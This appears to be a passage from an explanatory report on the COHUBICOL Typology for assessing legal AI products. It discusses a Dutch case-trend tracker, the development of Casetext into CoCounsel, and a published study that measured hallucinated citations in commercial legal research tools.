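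The assessors, Emilie van den Hoven, P. Meessen and Masha Medvedeva, had little to work from except promotional leaflets and the tracker itself. Recht.nl said it had trained language-processing software to match texts with legal categories, but did not say how often the software chose the right one. A lawyer who needs every case on a subject will not notice a judgment that the software has filed under another category. The software can also miss a mention of a case. The assessors guessed that it looks for ECLI numbers, the standard European identifiers for court decisions, which are easy to find because they have a fixed format. If they were right, a commentary that refers to a case only by name does not raise that case's ranking.

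Recht.nl disclosed even less about the ranking. It said it used several factors besides the date and number of mentions, but it did not fully list those factors or its sources, which included LinkedIn posts. The tracker showed 200 "trending" and 40 "top" cases. Most had only one or two mentions, so many must have tied, and subscribers could not tell how the software ranked those cases. A lawyer who acted on the suggestion to cancel her journals would also lose access to much of the discussion behind the ranking.

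COHUBICOL's main legal concern is a feedback loop in which lawyers see the listed cases and cite them, adding to the mentions that keep those cases on the list, while other cases are overlooked. The low counts make this more plausible, since one blog post prompted by the list could double a case's mentions. But COHUBICOL has no citation data to show that this happens, and it acknowledges that editors selected cases for lawyers long before software did. The cut-off at 200 cases allows a test, because cases just above and just below it should be similar. If the listed ones later received many more citations, the list would probably be the reason.

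COHUBICOL published a second assessment in July 2023, in which McBride and Medvedeva examined CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers that Casetext had built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Developers, students, judges and buyers

The COHUBICOL team approached each of its intended audiences differently. Its June 2023 tutorial in Braga was for developers of legal AI. The team planned to start with a detailed talk on one profile, followed by a group exercise. Participants would assess real products for technical problems and effects on legal protection, each from the standpoint of their own discipline.

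Students used the Typology before the public did. In *Critical Reflections on Computational Law*, Diver and Hildebrandt describe an eleven-lecture master's course they taught at Tel Aviv University in April and May 2022. For one class, students tried the filters, compared claims with their substantiation and asked what each product would add to legal practice. For a later class, they considered whether the systems had direct or indirect legal effect, for example under the EU data protection rule that restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

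The course also assigned each student one legal technology to write about. The research question, with an abstract and bibliography, counted for 20% of the grade and the final paper for 80%. Of the paper's suggested length of about 3,000 words, 1,000 were for the system's possible legal effects, 1,000 for the Rule of Law and legal protection by design, and only 500 for connecting the research question to the assigned technology. A student could therefore write a good paper without testing the maker's claims very hard, although the class exercises did cover how to test them.

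The team's record lists several workshops for judges and court staff in The Hague on 20 January 2023, about the forecasting site JURI SAYS. The organisers worked the Typology into the workshops, so the judges had the method available while looking at a prediction tool, much like the imaginary judge in the website's exercise. The record does not include their conclusions.

Lawyers who buy software heard about the Typology mainly through Hildebrandt's talks. After her May 2023 keynote at the Court of Justice of the European Union, Nidoy wrote that the method would help practitioners decide what to invest in and which claims to dismiss as "advertorial humbug". That November, in *AI for Cyberjustice*, a set of slides for a Council of Europe working group, Hildebrandt (2023) extended the intended audience to bar associations and legislatures. She advised asking which problems a technology solves,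 which it does not solve, and which it will create in the longer run, before weighing its risks and benefits. Recht.nl's tracker, for example, may solve the problem of volume, but lawyers still have to read the cases, and in the longer run it may narrow the range of cases they cite.

These events show that the team taught and promoted the method, but not that it helped anyone. COHUBICOL's list gives no attendance figures, feedback or results, and no sign that a developer changed a design or a law firm turned down a poor product. Researchers could partly test whether the method helps by giving two groups of lawyers the same brochure, training only one group in the method, and counting how many of the gaps in the evidence each group finds.

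### Profiles that stay as they were

Diver and colleagues say they decided not to update the profiles because the goal was to show what makers claim for each type of technology and how a buyer could investigate those claims. An old example can still do that, but it is less useful for comparing products on sale today.

Casetext shows how quickly a profile can become outdated. When the COHUBICOL team studied it, Casetext was an independent San Francisco company that offered legal research for $65 a month and advertised that it found cases Westlaw and LexisNexis missed. The team described three products: a research service, a search tool that matches passages by meaning, and Compose, a template-based drafting tool. On 1 March 2023, less than four months after the Typology came out, Casetext launched CoCounsel. According to Thomson Reuters' *From capability to confidence*, the company had early,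 exclusive access to GPT-4 and ran thousands of internal tests before the launch. Legal Dive later reported that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, was buying Casetext for $650 million.

In 2026 the product is called CoCounsel Legal and draws on Westlaw's own content. In *CoCounsel Legal features*, Thomson Reuters promises "AI you can stake your reputation on" and says the system works at the level of a senior associate. This is a more senior role than Casetext claimed for Compose, which it had advertised as an "automated associate". The new slogan also leaves the risk to reputation with the lawyer.

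In June 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced a CoCounsel workflow for internal investigations. It goes through emails, chat transcripts and other documents, identifies possible breaches of company policy and drafts a preliminary report. This is close to e-discovery, which the team had left out of the Typology. The report could have serious consequences for an employee it names, so excluding e-discovery looks harder to defend now than in 2022.

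In the old Casetext profile, COHUBICOL warned that lawyers might rely too heavily on one search system and that software for writing first drafts might shape how they draft. Both warnings fit CoCounsel at least as well as they fitted Compose. The profile does not mention the risk that software will invent law, and it had no reason to, because a search engine returns documents that exist and Compose used templates that lawyers maintained. A buyer who relied on the profile to decide what to ask about CoCounsel would therefore miss the best-known weakness of language models.

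### Testing the products directly

In her November 2023 slides, Hildebrandt wrote that generative tools might contribute to legal work if developers could prevent false references and let users check reliability. Vendors were already saying they had largely solved the problem. A Thomson Reuters executive said its method reduced hallucinations (false or made-up output) "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

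Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 legal questions to three commercial products: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4. Thomson Reuters developed it after acquiring Casetext, so its predecessors include two of the Typology's thirty systems.

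The researchers registered their questions publicly before the test, so that they could not later pick the ones that made the products look worst. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products' chat windows and checked by hand whether each answer was correct and whether the cited source supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

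| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over one in six |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% or 42% (the article gives both) | 25% | About one in three |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over one in six |

The last column makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it was, because it avoided many errors by giving no complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI and more than two fifths for Westlaw. All three products still hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

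Many of the errors would be hard for a busy lawyer to spot. When asked about searching a car whose driver has no identification, Lexis+ AI relied on the California decision *Arturo D.* and cited a later case, *People v. Lopez*, in support. *Lopez* is a real case and the link to it works, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* Magesh and colleagues conclude that LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free citations holds only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. The Typology's team might have interpreted the promise the same way from the company's website, but they would not have learned the error rate there.

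The figures describe the products as they were between March and May 2024, so they are not error rates for CoCounsel Legal or any other product on sale in 2026. They also do not show how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary work, because the researchers chose some questions to probe known weaknesses. But the products did best on the questions with false premises and worse on the kinds that lawyers are more likely to ask, so that choice does not explain the overall result.

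Such a test takes far more work than a profile, because people with legal training have to read long answers and check the citations. Researchers also need access to the product, and Thomson Reuters had not made its Westlaw tool generally available for research. Magesh and colleagues could still measure the errors even though the vendors had published few technical details about the design.

Knowing how a tool is designed still helps to explain its results. Ask Practical Law AI gave so many incomplete answers partly because it searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, a limit that a profile would record. A profile also covers questions that an accuracy test leaves out. Even if Lexis+ AI had answered all 202 questions correctly, its choice of precedents would still influence what lawyers argue, and it would matter who made that choice and how. Where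 the law is unsettled, there may also be no correct answer to grade against.

Many other evaluations of legal AI are narrower still. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on language models in law, found through searches in May 2024 and February 2025. It examines how researchers turn a legal activity into a task for a model and measure success. Of the 24 papers on predicting judgments, 23 treated prediction as sorting cases into categories, such as guilty or not guilty, and only six also asked for reasoning. Some studies judged written text by accuracy scores, which are poorly suited to it.

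Kelsall and colleagues argue that researchers often overlook the institutions and working practices in which people would use these tools. Their argument supports the Typology team's decision to ask who might use a system, where and for what, but it does not show that the team answered those questions well. The team worked mostly from documents and did not watch lawyers at work, so its account of how they might use a product is largely informed guesswork. Someone would have to observe lawyers to learn, for example, whether they check the citations in an AI-written memo before relying on it.

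### A benchmark without a score

COHUBICOL said the ultimate goal of the Braga tutorial was to provide "a benchmark" for measuring current and future legal AI. In computer science, a benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so two teams testing the same system should get about the same result. The Typology's method has no scale or pass mark. Diver and colleagues also distrust this kind of measurement, and the tutorial was meant to bring out differences between disciplines.

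The method can provide a benchmark in the looser sense of a standard set of questions that every vendor should be able to answer. A buyer would still want to know whether two competent assessors would find the same problems in the same product, and this can be tested even if a method produces no score.

Magesh and colleagues checked their own grading this way. A fourth person, working only from the written criteria, graded 48 answers that others had already graded, and matched their grades 85.4% of the time. Some agreement would arise by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 37%.

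The Braga exercise could have produced similar evidence if two groups had separately assessed the same product and listed the main issues they found. The organisers could then have counted how many issues appeared on both lists. Little overlap would suggest that a profile depends heavily on who wrote it. Differences between disciplines would not distort the comparison as long as both groups had the same mix of disciplines.

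### Reception

Much of the documented discussion of the Typology comes from its makers. Hildebrandt presented the method to Dutch judges in a 2024 article for *Rechtstreeks*, a journal of the Netherlands Council for the Judiciary. In the English abstract published by her Brussels research group, LSTS, she argues that lawyers need to look into design decisions so they can ask the right questions when they acquire legal technology, but need not become software developers to do so.

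Outside scholars, including Aidid and Alarie, have disputed Hildebrandt's theory of law, but this criticism does not amount to an evaluation of the Typology. Hildebrandt's slides for the Council of Europe list, as key reading on the problems with predictive AI, a paper that Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan contributed to COHUBICOL's 2023 conference. This suggests a shared concern about prediction, but it is not an endorsement of the Typology.

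A project at Durham University came closer to an outside trial. Its organisers, from law, computer science and marketing, accepted Hildebrandt's warning that legal technology could change law itself, but thought it "less clear" which methods were best for assessing the implications. They wanted to try a range of approaches and scheduled a seminar on the Typology's method for 26 January 2024, but postponed it. The trial would not have been fully independent, because McBride was to lead one of the project's seminars.
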